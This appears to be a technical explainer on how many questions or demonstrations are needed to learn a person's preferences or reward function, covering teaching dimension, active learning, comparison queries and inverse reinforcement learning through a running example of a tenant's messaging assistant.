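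Suppose the tenant's assistant can face five situations (the landlord has not replied, has refused and so on) and has four possible actions in each, such as waiting or sending a reminder. If it acts only once, S = 5, A = 4 and H = 1, so there are 20 state-action pairs. A fixed list needs 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 questions. An adaptive learner needs at least log₂(20!), which rounds up to 62, and the Ford–Johnson method achieves this minimum. The formula SA log₂(SA) gives 86, so an "of order" estimate can differ substantially from the actual number of questions.

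Most of these answers compare actions in different situations, such as waiting after a refusal and sending a reminder after silence. An assistant that acts once only needs to know the best of four actions in each of five situations, which takes 5 × 3 = 15 comparisons. Drago and colleagues accept that identifying a reward function generally takes more answers than finding a good policy, but argue that it is worth the extra answers because the reward function can be reused when the environment changes.

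With ten steps, the lower bounds rise to 1,900 questions for a fixed list and 611 for an adaptive learner. Even that many may not be enough. If A is better than B at step one and C is better than D at step two, the rankings don't show whether A followed by D is better than B followed by C. That depends on how much better A is than B and C is than D, so the learner also needs to ask about trade-offs between steps.

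### The cost of leaving out one question

Drago and colleagues also prove that leaving out a single necessary question can produce an error as large as the whole range of rewards. Suppose the omitted question is which of the assistant's top two options is better. All the other answers fit a reward function in which the first option is worth almost the maximum and the second almost nothing, but they fit the reverse equally well. A learner that picks the wrong function gives nearly the maximum reward to an almost worthless option.

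This result is stricter than most developers need. Consistent answers don't show how much better one option is than another, so the theorem must cover cases where the difference is enormous. In practice, the top two options might be nearly equally good, and confusing them would hardly matter.

The omission also matters only if the other answers don't settle the question. In a ranking of 20 options, 19 of the 190 pairs are neighbors. For any other pair, some third option lies between the two, and comparing each of them with it reveals their order. If all rankings are equally likely and the learner drops one of the 190 questions at random, there is a 90% chance that it loses no information. Otherwise, a guess is right half the time. The fixed list has to include every pair only because nobody knows in advance which options will be neighbors.

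### Rewards that depend on the whole history

These counts assume that an episode's value is the sum of separate rewards for each step. This assumption fails when a step's reward depends on earlier steps. For example, a legal threat may be reasonable after three ignored reminders but not as an opening move. If the reward can depend arbitrarily on everything that has happened, each of the (SA)^H possible episodes can have its own value.

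With 20 state-action pairs and ten steps, there are 20^10, or about 10 trillion, episodes to rank, whereas the additive version had only 200 rewards to learn. Every episode has to appear in at least one question, because an episode the person never judges could belong anywhere in the ranking. By the sorting bound, ranking all of them would take about 430 trillion answers. The number grows exponentially with H, so Drago and colleagues conclude that the general problem is intractable and that learners should assume additive rewards, at least as an approximation. Another option is to add the relevant history to the state, such as the number of reminders so far, which keeps the rewards additive but increases S.

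### What inconsistent answers change

If the person's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, choice frequencies reveal the sizes of the gaps. Drago and colleagues show that if the person could report the exact probability of preferring one option, the learner would need only H(SA − 1) questions, because it could compare the first option with the second, the second with the third and so on, and add up the gaps. That is 19 questions for the tenant's assistant, fewer than the 62 it needs when answers are perfectly consistent. The counting bound doesn't apply here because an exact probability can convey far more than one bit.

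Real people give one choice at a time, so the learner has to repeat each question to estimate the probability. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of answers that guarantees success is of order:

S⁴A⁴H ln(1/δ) / (ε²V²)

Here V is p(1 − p) for the most lopsided question in the chain, where p is the chance of one of the answers. V is largest, at 1/4, when both answers to every question are equally likely. Even in this most favorable case, the guarantee requires tens of millions of answers for 20 options, a tolerance of one unit of reward and a 5% chance of failure.

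It is a very loose upper bound. Drago and colleagues ran simulations with three states, three actions, five steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Even with a tolerance of 7.5, which requires almost no accuracy, the policies based on the learned rewards scored 3.572 on average, against a best possible score of 3.576.

Because V is in the denominator, questions measure gaps best when the person is nearly undecided. Misjudging the true probability by one percentage point changes the estimated gap by 0.04 if that probability is 50%, and by about 0.21 if it is 95%. The learner doesn't know at the start which pairs are close, so it has to use some answers to find out. In the simulations with three states and three actions, this search took an average of 4,300 rounds of questions when rewards went up to 1, and about 191,000 when they went up to 5. Stronger preferences made the problem harder, which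 Drago and colleagues see as a possible drawback of the Bradley–Terry model.

### Worst cases and typical cases

A worst-case bound describes the hardest target in the hypothesis class, which may be rare. Suppose there are 1,024 candidates, one of which has a 90% chance of being right, while the others share the remaining 10% equally. If the learner asks about the favorite first, it finishes after one question nine times out of ten and otherwise needs ten more. The worst case is 11 questions, but the average is two.

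Entropy measures how far such knowledge can reduce the average. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the candidates, where p is each candidate's probability. In this example it is about 1.5 bits, compared with ten if all the candidates were equally likely. No method can average fewer questions than the entropy. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016) explain in *Twenty (simple) questions* that the best choice of yes-or-no questions always has an average within one question of the entropy.

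Sergeev notes that the sorting bound holds for the average over all rankings as well as for the worst one. A learner that considers every ranking of 1,000 unrelated drafts equally likely should therefore expect to need more than 8,500 comparisons to find the tenant's ranking.

Structure can make typical cases much easier than the worst case. Jamieson and Nowak consider arrangements that require 999 comparisons unrepresentative. They show that if every ranking the features allow is equally likely, a learner that chooses its own comparisons needs on the order of d log n of them on average.

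Without features, confirming even a nearly certain guess takes many comparisons. Moran and Yehudayoff prove that the average number of comparisons needed to rank n items need not exceed the entropy plus 2n. If the developer is almost sure of the tenant's ranking, the entropy is close to zero, so about 2,000 comparisons are enough on average for 1,000 drafts. The number can't fall below 999 as long as every ranking remains possible, because any two drafts that are next to each other in the ranking could be in the opposite order unless the tenant has compared them.

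## What a teacher who knows the target would have to show

The teaching dimension gives another minimum, besides the one from counting candidates. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines it using *teaching sets*, which are sets of labeled examples that fit the target and no other candidate. Each target has a smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these. The teacher can choose different examples for each target, but must succeed with any learner that discards the candidates the examples contradict.

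In the worst case, a learner that picks its own questions needs at least as many answers as the teacher needs examples. The learner can't be sure of the target until its questions and answers have ruled out every other candidate, and at that point they form a teaching set. In *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) calculate the teaching dimension for several classes of preferences that depend on context, such as wanting legal language only in drafts that mention a deadline. They use it to show that their own method for learning these preferences asks close to the minimum number of questions.

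### Easy and hard targets

A teacher can convey the tenant's formality cutoff with two drafts, one on each side of it. If scores come in fixed steps, two drafts are enough whether there are a thousand possible scores or a million.

Now suppose the tenant objects to exactly one of the 1,000 drafts, or to none. If the tenant objects to draft 412, the teacher only has to show that draft. If the tenant objects to none, the teacher has to show all 1,000, because each accepted draft rules out an objection to that draft only.

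No hypothesis class of this size has a higher teaching dimension. A teacher can always rule out the other candidates one at a time, so N candidates never require more than N − 1 examples, and this class of 1,001 requires the full 1,000. But Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever the teaching dimension is this high, removing a single candidate lowers it to one. Here that candidate is "no objections," and the average over all 1,001 targets is just under two examples. The teaching dimension can therefore depend entirely on one target, though that target may matter a great deal, for instance to a developer who wants to establish that an assistant never does something.

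Many rules fall between these extremes. Suppose each draft has ten yes-or-no features, and the tenant accepts a draft only if it is polite, mentions a deadline and does not threaten legal action. A teacher can convey this rule with five examples. The teacher first shows two accepted drafts that differ in the other seven features, so the learner can see that those seven don't matter. The teacher then shows three rejected drafts, each of which matches the first accepted draft except that it breaks a different requirement. Goldman and Kearns prove that no smaller set works. In general, a rule with r requirements takes r + 2 examples, or r + 1 if it has a requirement for every feature.

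### Why a teacher can beat the counting minimum

There are 3^10 = 59,049 rules of this kind, since the tenant can require each feature, forbid it or not care about it. A counting argument gives a minimum of 16 answers, but the teacher needed only five examples.

The counting argument assumes that each question depends only on earlier answers, so the answers are the only source of information. A teacher who knows the target can choose examples based on it, so the choice also conveys information. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 kinds of draft, so choosing one can convey up to ten bits, and its label adds at most one more.

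In the extreme case, the tenant likes exactly one of 1,024 drafts, and the teacher points to it. The teaching dimension is 1 and the counting minimum is 10. Both are valid lower bounds for a learner that can only ask about one draft at a time, but that learner may need 1,023 questions.

### Teaching the tenant's ranking

If the 1,000 drafts are unrelated, a teacher can convey the tenant's full ranking with 999 comparisons, one for each pair of adjacent drafts in the ranking. The learner can infer the order of every other pair from these. All 999 are necessary because no other comparison reveals the order of two adjacent drafts.

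A learner needs at least 8,530 comparisons to find the same ranking. Picking out one ranking from all the possible ones takes about 8,529 bits, and 999 answers supply at most 999 bits. The other 7,530 or so come from the teacher's choice of pairs.

A teacher who knows the target doesn't always need fewer comparisons than a learner. To establish which of 1,000 unrelated drafts is best, both need 999.

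When the tenant's approval is a weighted sum of features, a region of possible weights gives the tenant's ranking, and along each side of that region two drafts tie. The teacher needs to show how the tenant ranks each of these pairs, and all the other comparisons follow. With two features, the region is a wedge, so two comparisons teach the ranking of any number of drafts. With ten features, the region has at least ten sides. It has at most 999, because only neighbors in the ranking can tie along a side, and 1,000 drafts have 999 pairs of neighbors. The exact number depends on the tenant's weights and on how the features vary among the drafts.

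The number of comparisons the teacher must show is usually near the bottom of the range. In *Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries*, Kumar, Singla and colleagues (2020) calculate the average number of sides per region. They prove that this average grows in proportion to the number of features and stays bounded however many items there are to rank. Their proof is for people who prefer whatever is closest to an ideal, but the same calculation works for weighted sums. For 1,000 drafts and ten features, the average is about 18 comparisons, compared with a counting minimum of 153. This average treats all the possible rankings as equally likely.

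A computer can find these comparisons quickly if it is given the weights. For each of the 999 neighboring pairs, it solves a linear program (a standard kind of optimization problem) to check whether the other answers imply that pair's result.

### An agreed order of candidates

The teaching dimension assumes the learner has no reason to favor one candidate over another. *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) lets the teacher and learner agree on an order of preference beforehand. The learner then picks the most preferred candidate that fits the examples, so the teacher can ignore every candidate the learner likes less than the target. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples the hardest target needs under the best possible order.

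Suppose the learner assumes that the tenant has no objections until an example shows one. The teacher then needs no examples to convey "no objections" and one example to convey each of the other 1,000 targets, so the dimension falls from 1,000 to 1.

The recursive teaching dimension is an older version that builds the order in stages. The teacher starts with the candidates that are easiest to distinguish from all the others, sets them aside and repeats this with the rest. In the example, the 1,000 candidates with one objection come first and need one example each, which leaves only "no objections," which needs none. The dimension is the largest number of examples that any target needs at its stage. Gao and colleagues show that it equals the preference-based version whenever the number of candidates is finite.

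The two can differ greatly when there are infinitely many possible behaviors. If the formality cutoff can be any number, no finite set of examples identifies it exactly, because there is always another cutoff in the gap between the accepted and rejected drafts, so the recursive dimension is infinite. But if the learner always picks the highest cutoff consistent with the examples, one accepted draft exactly at the cutoff is enough.

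Gao and colleagues also prove that six examples can teach any yes-or-no rule based on a weighted sum, however many features there are. This result is of limited use for the tenant because it requires a teacher who is free to invent examples with any feature values. Those values are exact real numbers, which can carry unlimited information, while a choice among 1,000 existing drafts carries only a limited amount.

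Agreements between teacher and learner can also make the problem trivial. The teacher and learner could number the drafts and the candidates, and let draft 7 stand for candidate 7 whatever the tenant thinks of it. Most researchers exclude such codes with a rule that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. Under this rule, once the teacher's examples have led the learner to the target, further correct examples must not change the learner's conclusion. The code breaks the rule because, if draft 9 were added, the learner could no longer tell which candidate the teacher meant. An order of preference satisfies the rule because further correct examples can eliminate only the target's rivals.

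Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, find the smallest number of examples possible under this rule. They require only that no two candidates each fit the other's examples. Suppose four drafts are arranged in a circle and the tenant likes two adjacent ones. Ordinarily the teacher has to show both, since draft 1 could go with draft 2 or draft 4. But the teacher and learner could agree that the teacher always shows the first of the two, going clockwise. Showing draft 1 then means the tenant likes 1 and 2, showing draft 2 means 2 and 3, and so on, so one example is enough, which no single order of preference can achieve.

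| What the teacher and learner agree on | Tenant objects to at most one of 1,000 drafts | Tenant likes two neighbors in a circle of four drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 examples | 2 |
| An order of preference | 1 | 2 |
| Any scheme that further correct examples can't upset | 1 | 1 |

The lower numbers depend on how the learner chooses among candidates that fit the examples. Mansouri, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching*, treat all these schemes as special cases of a learner with preferences, and point out that the teacher and learner must share them. If the teacher is mistaken about the learner's preferences, the learner may settle on a different candidate that fits the examples equally well. Preferences also can't replace evidence when the learner has no teacher. It may guess correctly that the tenant has no objections, but it still needs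 1,000 answers to be sure.

### Teaching a reward function

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) applies these ideas to systems that act over several steps. The teacher demonstrates good actions, and the learner uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward function behind them. Each demonstrated action amounts to several comparisons, because it shows that the action is at least as good as each alternative.

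The teacher doesn't need to single out the true weights, only to rule out those that would lead to a different policy. The method has five steps:

1. Find the best policy for the true weights. For every action in every state, calculate how much of each feature the agent can expect to collect if it takes that action and follows the best policy afterward.
2. For every state, write down that the best action is worth at least as much as each alternative: w · (μ_best − μ_other) ≥ 0. Here w is the list of weights, and each μ is a list of expected feature totals from step 1. Each inequality allows only the weights on one side of a flat boundary, which form a half-space.
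3. Use linear programming to remove every inequality that follows from the others.
4. List the possible demonstrations, and note which of the remaining inequalities each one establishes.
5. Choose the demonstration that establishes the most inequalities, then the one that adds the most to those, and continue until they are all covered.

Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The goal is in the top left corner, and a grey cell lies between it and the top right corner. The other cells are white, and rewards count 10% less with each step of delay. Only two inequalities remain after the third step: the reward for a white cell is not positive, and the penalty for a grey cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. A demonstration from the top right corner establishes both, because the agent takes two extra steps to avoid the grey cell. Where avoiding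 the grey cell takes no extra steps, a demonstration shows only that grey is no better than white.

The last step is a set cover problem, in which the aim is to choose the fewest sets that together contain every item. Goldman and Kearns had already shown that finding the smallest teaching set for a given target is equivalent to this problem, with each example covering the candidates it rules out. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Brown and Niekum choose examples greedily, which can take more examples than necessary, but only by a factor that grows logarithmically with the size of the problem.

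Brown and Niekum state a different guarantee, of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. That figure normally means that a fixed number of greedy choices covers at least 63% as much as the best possible set of the same size. It doesn't limit how many demonstrations it takes to cover everything, so the demonstration counts they report may be higher than the true minimum.

On 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features, the method selected an average of 17.16 state-action pairs, each showing the best action in one cell. The teacher therefore showed the best action in roughly a fifth of the 81 cells, and the learned policy chose a wrong action in 0.67% of cells on average. If there are four actions per cell, as in the small example, each demonstration is equivalent to at most three pairwise comparisons, or about 51 in total.

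An earlier method selects demonstrations that shrink the estimated volume of possible weights. Its most careful version stopped after fewer pairs, 8.45 on average, but the learned policy was wrong in 18.6% of cells. One reason is that if two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the remaining weights lie on a flat slice with no volume, so the method stops even though many different weights are still possible.

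Brown and Niekum also compared their teacher with learners that chose their own questions, on 100 random 10×10 grids with ten features. The learner picked a starting cell and received the best path from there. With one strategy, the learner picked the cell where its policy might plausibly be losing the most reward, and it did nearly as well as the teacher. With another, it picked the cell where it was least sure which action to take, and in the long run it did no better than with random questions. Demonstrations may make this gap look small, because even a poorly chosen starting cell yields inequalities from a whole path, while a comparison yields only one.

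*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to comparisons and other kinds of feedback. With five examples of each kind in a small grid, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights the most, but with unlimited examples, comparisons did, because a person can compare any two courses of action, including two bad ones.

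Larian and colleagues also had the teacher choose which environments to use. They generated 50 grid layouts and set aside ten for testing. Rewards learned from the teacher's comparisons led to the best possible behavior in the ten unseen layouts, but rewards learned from the same number of randomly chosen comparisons did not. The teacher's comparisons came from 6.3 layouts on average and the random ones from 7.2, so the advantage didn't come from seeing more layouts. In a similar test with lava to avoid, many random comparisons were uninformative because the two paths being compared rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

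### Teaching a learner that copies actions

A learner can also copy the demonstrated actions without inferring a reward function, which is called behavior cloning. Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, study a learner that gives each action a weighted score and takes the highest-scoring one. Their example is a game with six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The player must pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of those tied for the most.

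A teacher can teach the whole rule with two of the 15,624 possible boards. In one, the correct choice is in slot 1 and the diamond in slot 6 has one edge fewer, which shows that an extra edge outweighs being five places further right. The other board has a tie, and the teacher picks the diamond on the right.

Two boards are enough because the learner considers only the slot number and the number of edges. It only has to learn that both count in a diamond's favor and that one edge is worth more than five places. A learner that lacked these features, or had many others, could need far more examples.

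Bharti and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of demonstrations is NP-hard for this kind of learner too. A greedy method finds a set that exceeds the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions. The problem is hard because one demonstration can settle several comparisons, and different demonstrations can settle some of the same ones. The tenant's ranking doesn't have this difficulty, because each comparison defines one side of the region and the teacher has to show them all.

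### People as teachers

Brown and Niekum's method starts from the true reward weights, and anyone who could write those down wouldn't need to teach by example. Most people who judge an AI system's outputs can't write them down. The tenant can say which of two drafts is better, but can't work out which 18 of the 499,500 pairs would determine the ranking.

Even if someone else picked those pairs, the tenant might not judge them reliably. Adjacent drafts in a ranking of 1,000 are often almost tied. With a reward gap of 0.1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives only a 52.5% chance that the tenant picks the better draft. A minimal teaching set also has no spare examples that could reveal a mistake.

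*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) acknowledges that the true reward is often hard to define or known only implicitly, and that the best examples for complex skills can be too hard to compute. It proposes finding the best examples for a simpler skill and using them to train novices, in the hope that the novices will teach other skills better too. Earlier studies of learning from demonstrations found this kind of guidance effective.

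Brown and Niekum cite experiments in which people demonstrated a task differently when teaching it than when simply doing it. To account for this, they built a learner that looks for rewards that would make the demonstrations both correct and well chosen. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random sets of preferences, it learned more from each demonstration than a standard learner did. However, their own algorithm had chosen the demonstrations. If a human teacher carelessly left out an important case, this learner could treat that case as unimportant.

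*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes human input as routinely suboptimal. It builds on methods that identify which features a person's demonstrations leave unclear. The robot then asks the person to compare options to clarify those features, so the person no longer has to work out which examples the robot needs.

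## What a learner gains by choosing its own comparisons

The tenant's assistant has no teacher who knows the target, so a learning program has to find the target by asking the tenant questions. The program can choose each question based on earlier answers, and how much this helps depends on which questions are available. The counts below assume that the tenant always answers correctly.

Binary search, which located the tenant's formality cutoff earlier, is the best case. Each answer halves the remaining range, so 20 answers are enough to find a cutoff among a million possible scores. Judgments on 20 drafts picked at random would typically leave about 100,000 possible positions for the cutoff.

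### Splitting the candidates

The same idea works for any finite set of candidates:

1. Keep every candidate that fits all the answers so far.
2. For each available question, count how many of these candidates predict each answer.
3. Ask the question that divides them most evenly.
4. Discard the candidates that predicted the wrong answer, and repeat until one is left.

If some candidates are more likely than others, the learner adds up their probabilities instead of counting them. The tenant's ten weights can take infinitely many values, but a program can draw a few thousand sets of weights that fit the answers so far and look for the pair of drafts that splits those sets most evenly.

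This rule is greedy because it looks only one question ahead. An uneven split is sometimes better, if it leaves a group of candidates that later questions can halve quickly. Dasgupta proves in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* that when all N candidates are equally likely, the greedy rule's average number of questions is at most 4 ln N times the best possible average. This guarantee is weak for large classes. The tenant's 1,000 drafts have about 2^153 possible rankings, so the factor is about 424. Even if the best strategy averaged 153 questions, the guarantee would allow the greedy rule to average about 65,000. When candidates have very unequal probabilities, the greedy rule can do much worse than the best strategy. In one of Dasgupta's examples, which has 2n + 1 candidates, the best strategy averages fewer than three questions and the greedy rule averages at least n/2.

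### When no question splits the candidates

The greedy rule can't help if every available question separates only a few candidates from the rest. For example, if the tenant objects to at most one of 1,000 drafts, each question about a draft separates one candidate from all the others. Dasgupta shows that using a weighted sum of features doesn't prevent this.

Suppose each draft has two feature scores, and the 1,000 drafts form a circle when plotted by those scores. The tenant accepts the drafts on one side of a straight line and rejects the rest. A line can separate any single draft from the others, so the tenant might accept only one draft, which could be any of the 1,000, or none. To establish that the tenant accepts none, the learner has to ask about every draft.

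Tolerating some error hardly helps. In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, Dasgupta divides the circle into arcs that each contain a share ε of the drafts. If the tolerated error ε is 1%, there are 100 arcs, and the tenant might accept only the drafts in one of them. To find that arc even half the time, the learner has to try about 50 arcs. So the number of questions is of order 1/ε, the same as for a learner that asks about random drafts.

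Only tenants who accept or reject nearly everything are this difficult. If the tenant accepts 20% of the drafts, a learner that asks about drafts at random finds an accepted one after about five questions. Two binary searches, of at most ten questions each, then find the two ends of the accepted arc. If every possible division of the circle is equally likely, Dasgupta's formula gives an average of at most about 42 questions for 1,000 drafts.

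Finding the first accepted draft takes a number of questions that depends on the tenant but not on the tolerance, and after that, extra precision takes few more questions. For this reason, Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman warn that lower bounds of order 1/ε need careful interpretation. They prove that in many problems where active learning seemed useless, it helps as the tolerance shrinks, often exponentially.

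Averaging over targets doesn't always help. If the tenant accepts exactly ten of the 1,000 drafts and those ten have nothing in common, the learner has to find all ten, which takes about 910 questions on average, whatever order it asks them in.

The *star number* measures how bad the worst case can be. It is the size of the largest set of drafts for which some candidate has, for each draft, a rival that disagrees with it on that draft and no other in the set. For drafts on a circle, the set can be as large as the circle allows. Wang and Dughmi (2026) explain in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* that an infinite class with a finite star number needs on the order of log(1/ε) questions, while a class with an unlimited star number needs at least on the order of 1/ε in the worst case. Both results assume that the learner can ask only about existing drafts.

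### Writing new drafts to ask about

A learner that can write its own drafts can avoid the problem with the circle. Even a line that cuts off only one draft at the edge of the circle divides the whole plane in two, so a draft with extreme feature scores, far outside the circle, is about equally likely to fall on either side. Asking about a few such drafts shows which way the line runs, and further questions locate it. According to *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best known method of this kind needs about d log n questions for n drafts and d features, ignoring smaller factors. A learner limited to existing drafts needs on the order of n questions in the worst case.

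Inventing drafts doesn't help with every class. Wang and Dughmi give the example of someone who accepts only values within an interval. If the tenant accepts only drafts of 61 to 63 words, a learner that has never seen an accepted draft has to keep trying lengths until the tenant accepts one.

Invented questions can also be hard to answer because, as Dasgupta points out, they may be unnatural enough to confuse the person judging them. An extremely polite three-word message that includes a legal threat would probably be confusing in this way. Ge and colleagues are more optimistic about text, citing evidence that programs can generate informative artificial examples for text classification.

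Black and colleagues avoid invented drafts by narrowing the class of possible rules. Suppose the tenant's rule is a cutoff on one of ten features, but the learner doesn't know which. A separate binary search on each feature would take about 10 × log₂ 1,000, or 100 questions. Their method searches all ten features at once, choosing questions so that every few answers eliminate either a feature or a fixed share of the drafts. The total is of order 10 + log₂ 1,000, or about 20 before the constant factor.

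Inventing examples also helps with pairwise comparisons. To find out how many words a point of politeness is worth, the learner can write two drafts that differ by one point of politeness and 30 words. If the tenant prefers the politer draft, the next pair can differ by 45 words, and so on. Ge and colleagues run this kind of binary search on each weight in turn. For ten nonnegative weights that add up to 1, their method takes at most about 72 comparisons to get within a total distance of 0.01 of the true weights.

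A learner that sees random pairs may never find the weights. If one draft in every pair is better on all ten features, the tenant always picks it, whatever the weights are. Predicting the tenant's choices is easier than finding the weights, because the choices in pairs like these are easy to predict. Ge and colleagues show that on the order of d/ε random pairs are enough for accurate prediction.

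### Combining comparisons with yes-or-no judgments

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, take another approach. Their learner asks only about existing items but can ask two kinds of question: whether a person likes a film, for instance, and which of two films the person likes more. The aim is to find out which items the person likes. For two features, the method goes as follows:

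1. Pick 30 undecided drafts at random and ask the tenant to accept or reject each one.
2. Use comparisons to find the accepted draft the tenant likes least and the rejected draft the tenant likes most. These are the closest to the line on each side.
3. Draw the smallest polygon around the accepted drafts in the sample, and extend the two edges that meet at the least-liked one. Mark every draft inside this wedge as accepted. Do the same for the rejected drafts, starting from the most-liked one.
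4. Repeat with the drafts that are still undecided.

The third step is safe because approval is a weighted sum. If moving from the best rejected draft toward either of two others lowers the tenant's approval, then moving further in those directions, or in any mixture of them, lowers it too.

On the circle, suppose again that the tenant accepts only draft 412. The tenant probably rejects all 30 sampled drafts, and 29 comparisons then find the one the tenant dislikes least, which is likely to be near draft 412. The wedge for that sampled draft covers the whole circle except the gaps on either side of the draft, so these 59 questions settle about nine-tenths of the drafts. A second round leaves about ten undecided. Yes-or-no questions alone could take 1,000, because a rejection doesn't indicate where to look next.

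Kane and colleagues generalize this with the *inference dimension*. It is the smallest number k such that, in any group of k drafts and under any candidate rule, the answer for at least one draft can be inferred from the answers about the others. For a cutoff on a line, k is 3. If the lowest and highest of three drafts get the same answer, so does the middle one. If they get different answers, the middle draft matches one of them, and the answer for that matching draft follows from the other two. When the rule is a straight line dividing drafts described by two features, k is 5 with comparisons and unlimited without them.

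When the inference dimension is small, the learner can infer most other drafts from a random sample. In any group of 4k + 1 drafts, it can set aside one that it can infer from the others, then another, until fewer than k are left. So more than three-quarters of the drafts can each be inferred from the others in the group. A new draft added to 4k random ones is as likely as any of them to be inferable, so after asking about those 4k, the learner can infer more than three-quarters of the remaining drafts on average. Repeating this until every draft is labeled takes on the order of k log k × log n questions. In the worst case, no method can label k drafts with fewer than order k questions.

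With three or more features, the inference dimension can be unlimited again. Kane and colleagues construct n items and n + 1 candidate rules that all put the items in the same order. Comparisons then give no information about which rule is right, and the learner needs order n questions. They prove that either of two assumptions rules this out:

- **Bounded precision.** If B bits are enough to write down each draft's feature scores, the count is of order B log n, apart from smaller factors.
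- **A margin.** If no draft lies too close to the boundary, the count is of order d log(ρ/γ) log n, again apart from smaller factors. Here γ is the smallest distance allowed and ρ is the size of the largest list of feature scores. Because only the logarithm matters, the margin can be very small.

The saving appears only with large collections. Ten whole-number scores from 0 to 10 take about 40 bits, so B log₂ n is about 400 for 1,000 drafts, and the omitted constants and smaller factors could easily cancel the saving. For a billion drafts, B log₂ n is only about 1,200.

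Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, restore the gain in higher dimensions by making assumptions about how the items are distributed. One of their guarantees covers log-concave distributions, which include bell curves and uniform distributions over any convex shape. For these, a learner that chooses both kinds of question needs on the order of d log(1/ε) questions, which is close to the counting minimum. Comparisons help because the acceptance threshold cancels out when the tenant compares two drafts, so the learner can work out the weights first and then find the threshold.

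Neither choosing the questions nor asking for comparisons is enough alone. If the items are spread evenly through a ball, a learner that compares random items still needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons. A learner that chooses its questions but can ask only for yes-or-no judgments needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) judgments with d features. The exponent is 1/3 for two features and 9/11 for ten, and it approaches 1 as features are added, so the advantage over random questions almost disappears.

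Hopkins and colleagues also consider a learner that must never be wrong but may say it doesn't know. Their result requires that, after suitable rescaling, few items have extreme scores and no thin slab of the feature space contains a large share of the items. The learner then needs on the order of d log²(1/ε) judgments. With yes-or-no judgments alone, the number grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−1)/2). For ten features, halving the tolerance multiplies this lower bound by about 23.

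### Ranking the tenant's drafts

In the running example, the tenant only compares drafts, but the developer may want the whole ranking. Jamieson and Nowak give a method for people who prefer whatever is closest to their ideal. The method takes the drafts in random order and adds them to the ranking one at a time. It asks the tenant to compare a new draft with a ranked one only when the feature scores and earlier answers don't already settle the comparison.

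Earlier answers settle most new comparisons, because each answer shrinks the region that could contain the tenant's ideal. Once k drafts are ranked, the chance that a comparison with the next draft is still open is at most of order d/k². There are k such comparisons, so the new draft needs about d/k questions. Adding these up over all the drafts gives the average of order d log n mentioned earlier. With ten features, the 500th draft usually needs no questions.

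Choosing pairs at random is impractical for this purpose. The sample must include every pair that a teacher would have to show, and with ten features there are at least ten of these. Asking about a random half of the 499,500 pairs would succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts. An even chance of success requires asking about at least 466,000 pairs.

Jamieson and Nowak's model differs from the running example in that someone with an ideal can find a draft too polite, whereas with a weighted sum, extra politeness always helps or always hurts. They note that their model includes weighted sums as the case where the ideal is extremely far away. Because the ideal-point model allows more rankings, its counting minimum for 1,000 drafts and ten features is about 168 answers, compared with 153 for the tenant.

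In their simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 features, the number of questions never exceeded twice the minimum. If the same holds for the tenant's 1,000 drafts, the ranking takes between 153 and about 306 comparisons. At four seconds each, that is about 20 minutes at most. This estimate is for typical rankings, and an awkward arrangement could take more. Even for an awkward arrangement, a 1976 method by Fredman that Kane and colleagues describe needs only order n + d log n comparisons, which is about 1,100 before multiplying by the constant factor.

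Choosing the comparisons helps much less if the developer can accept some mistakes. Predicting 99% of the tenant's choices between random pairs, for example, takes on the order of d/ε random questions, or 1,000. A comparison is a yes-or-no question about the difference between two drafts' feature scores, with no threshold to find. For questions of this form, *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) cites earlier proofs that on the order of d log(1/ε) chosen questions, or about 66, are enough if the differences follow a well-behaved distribution such as a bell curve. Both figures leave out constant factors, but they suggest that choosing reduces the number of questions ten- or twentyfold, compared with more than a thousandfold for the exact ranking. Nearly all of that larger reduction comes from drafts that are almost tied.

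### Choosing environments to learn a reward function

A learner can also choose the situations in which it watches a person act. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) assume that the learner can design any environment with a fixed set of states and see what the person would do in every state. They also assume that the person always acts optimally.

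In the first stage, the learner pairs up the states and lets the person either stay in a state or move to its partner. The choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. The better state in each pair goes on to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until one is left. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

In the second stage, the learner uses gambles to measure how strongly the person prefers some states to others, which a ranking doesn't show. In each remaining state, the person can either stay there or take a gamble that leads to the worst state forever with probability α and otherwise to the best. Binary search finds the α at which the person is indifferent, which gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

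With d states and a tolerance of ε, the number of environments is of order log(d/ε), or about 20 for 100 states and a tolerance of 0.01. This logarithm counts whole policies rather than single judgments. Each demonstration shows the person's choice in all 100 states, so the 20 demonstrations contain about 2,000 choices.

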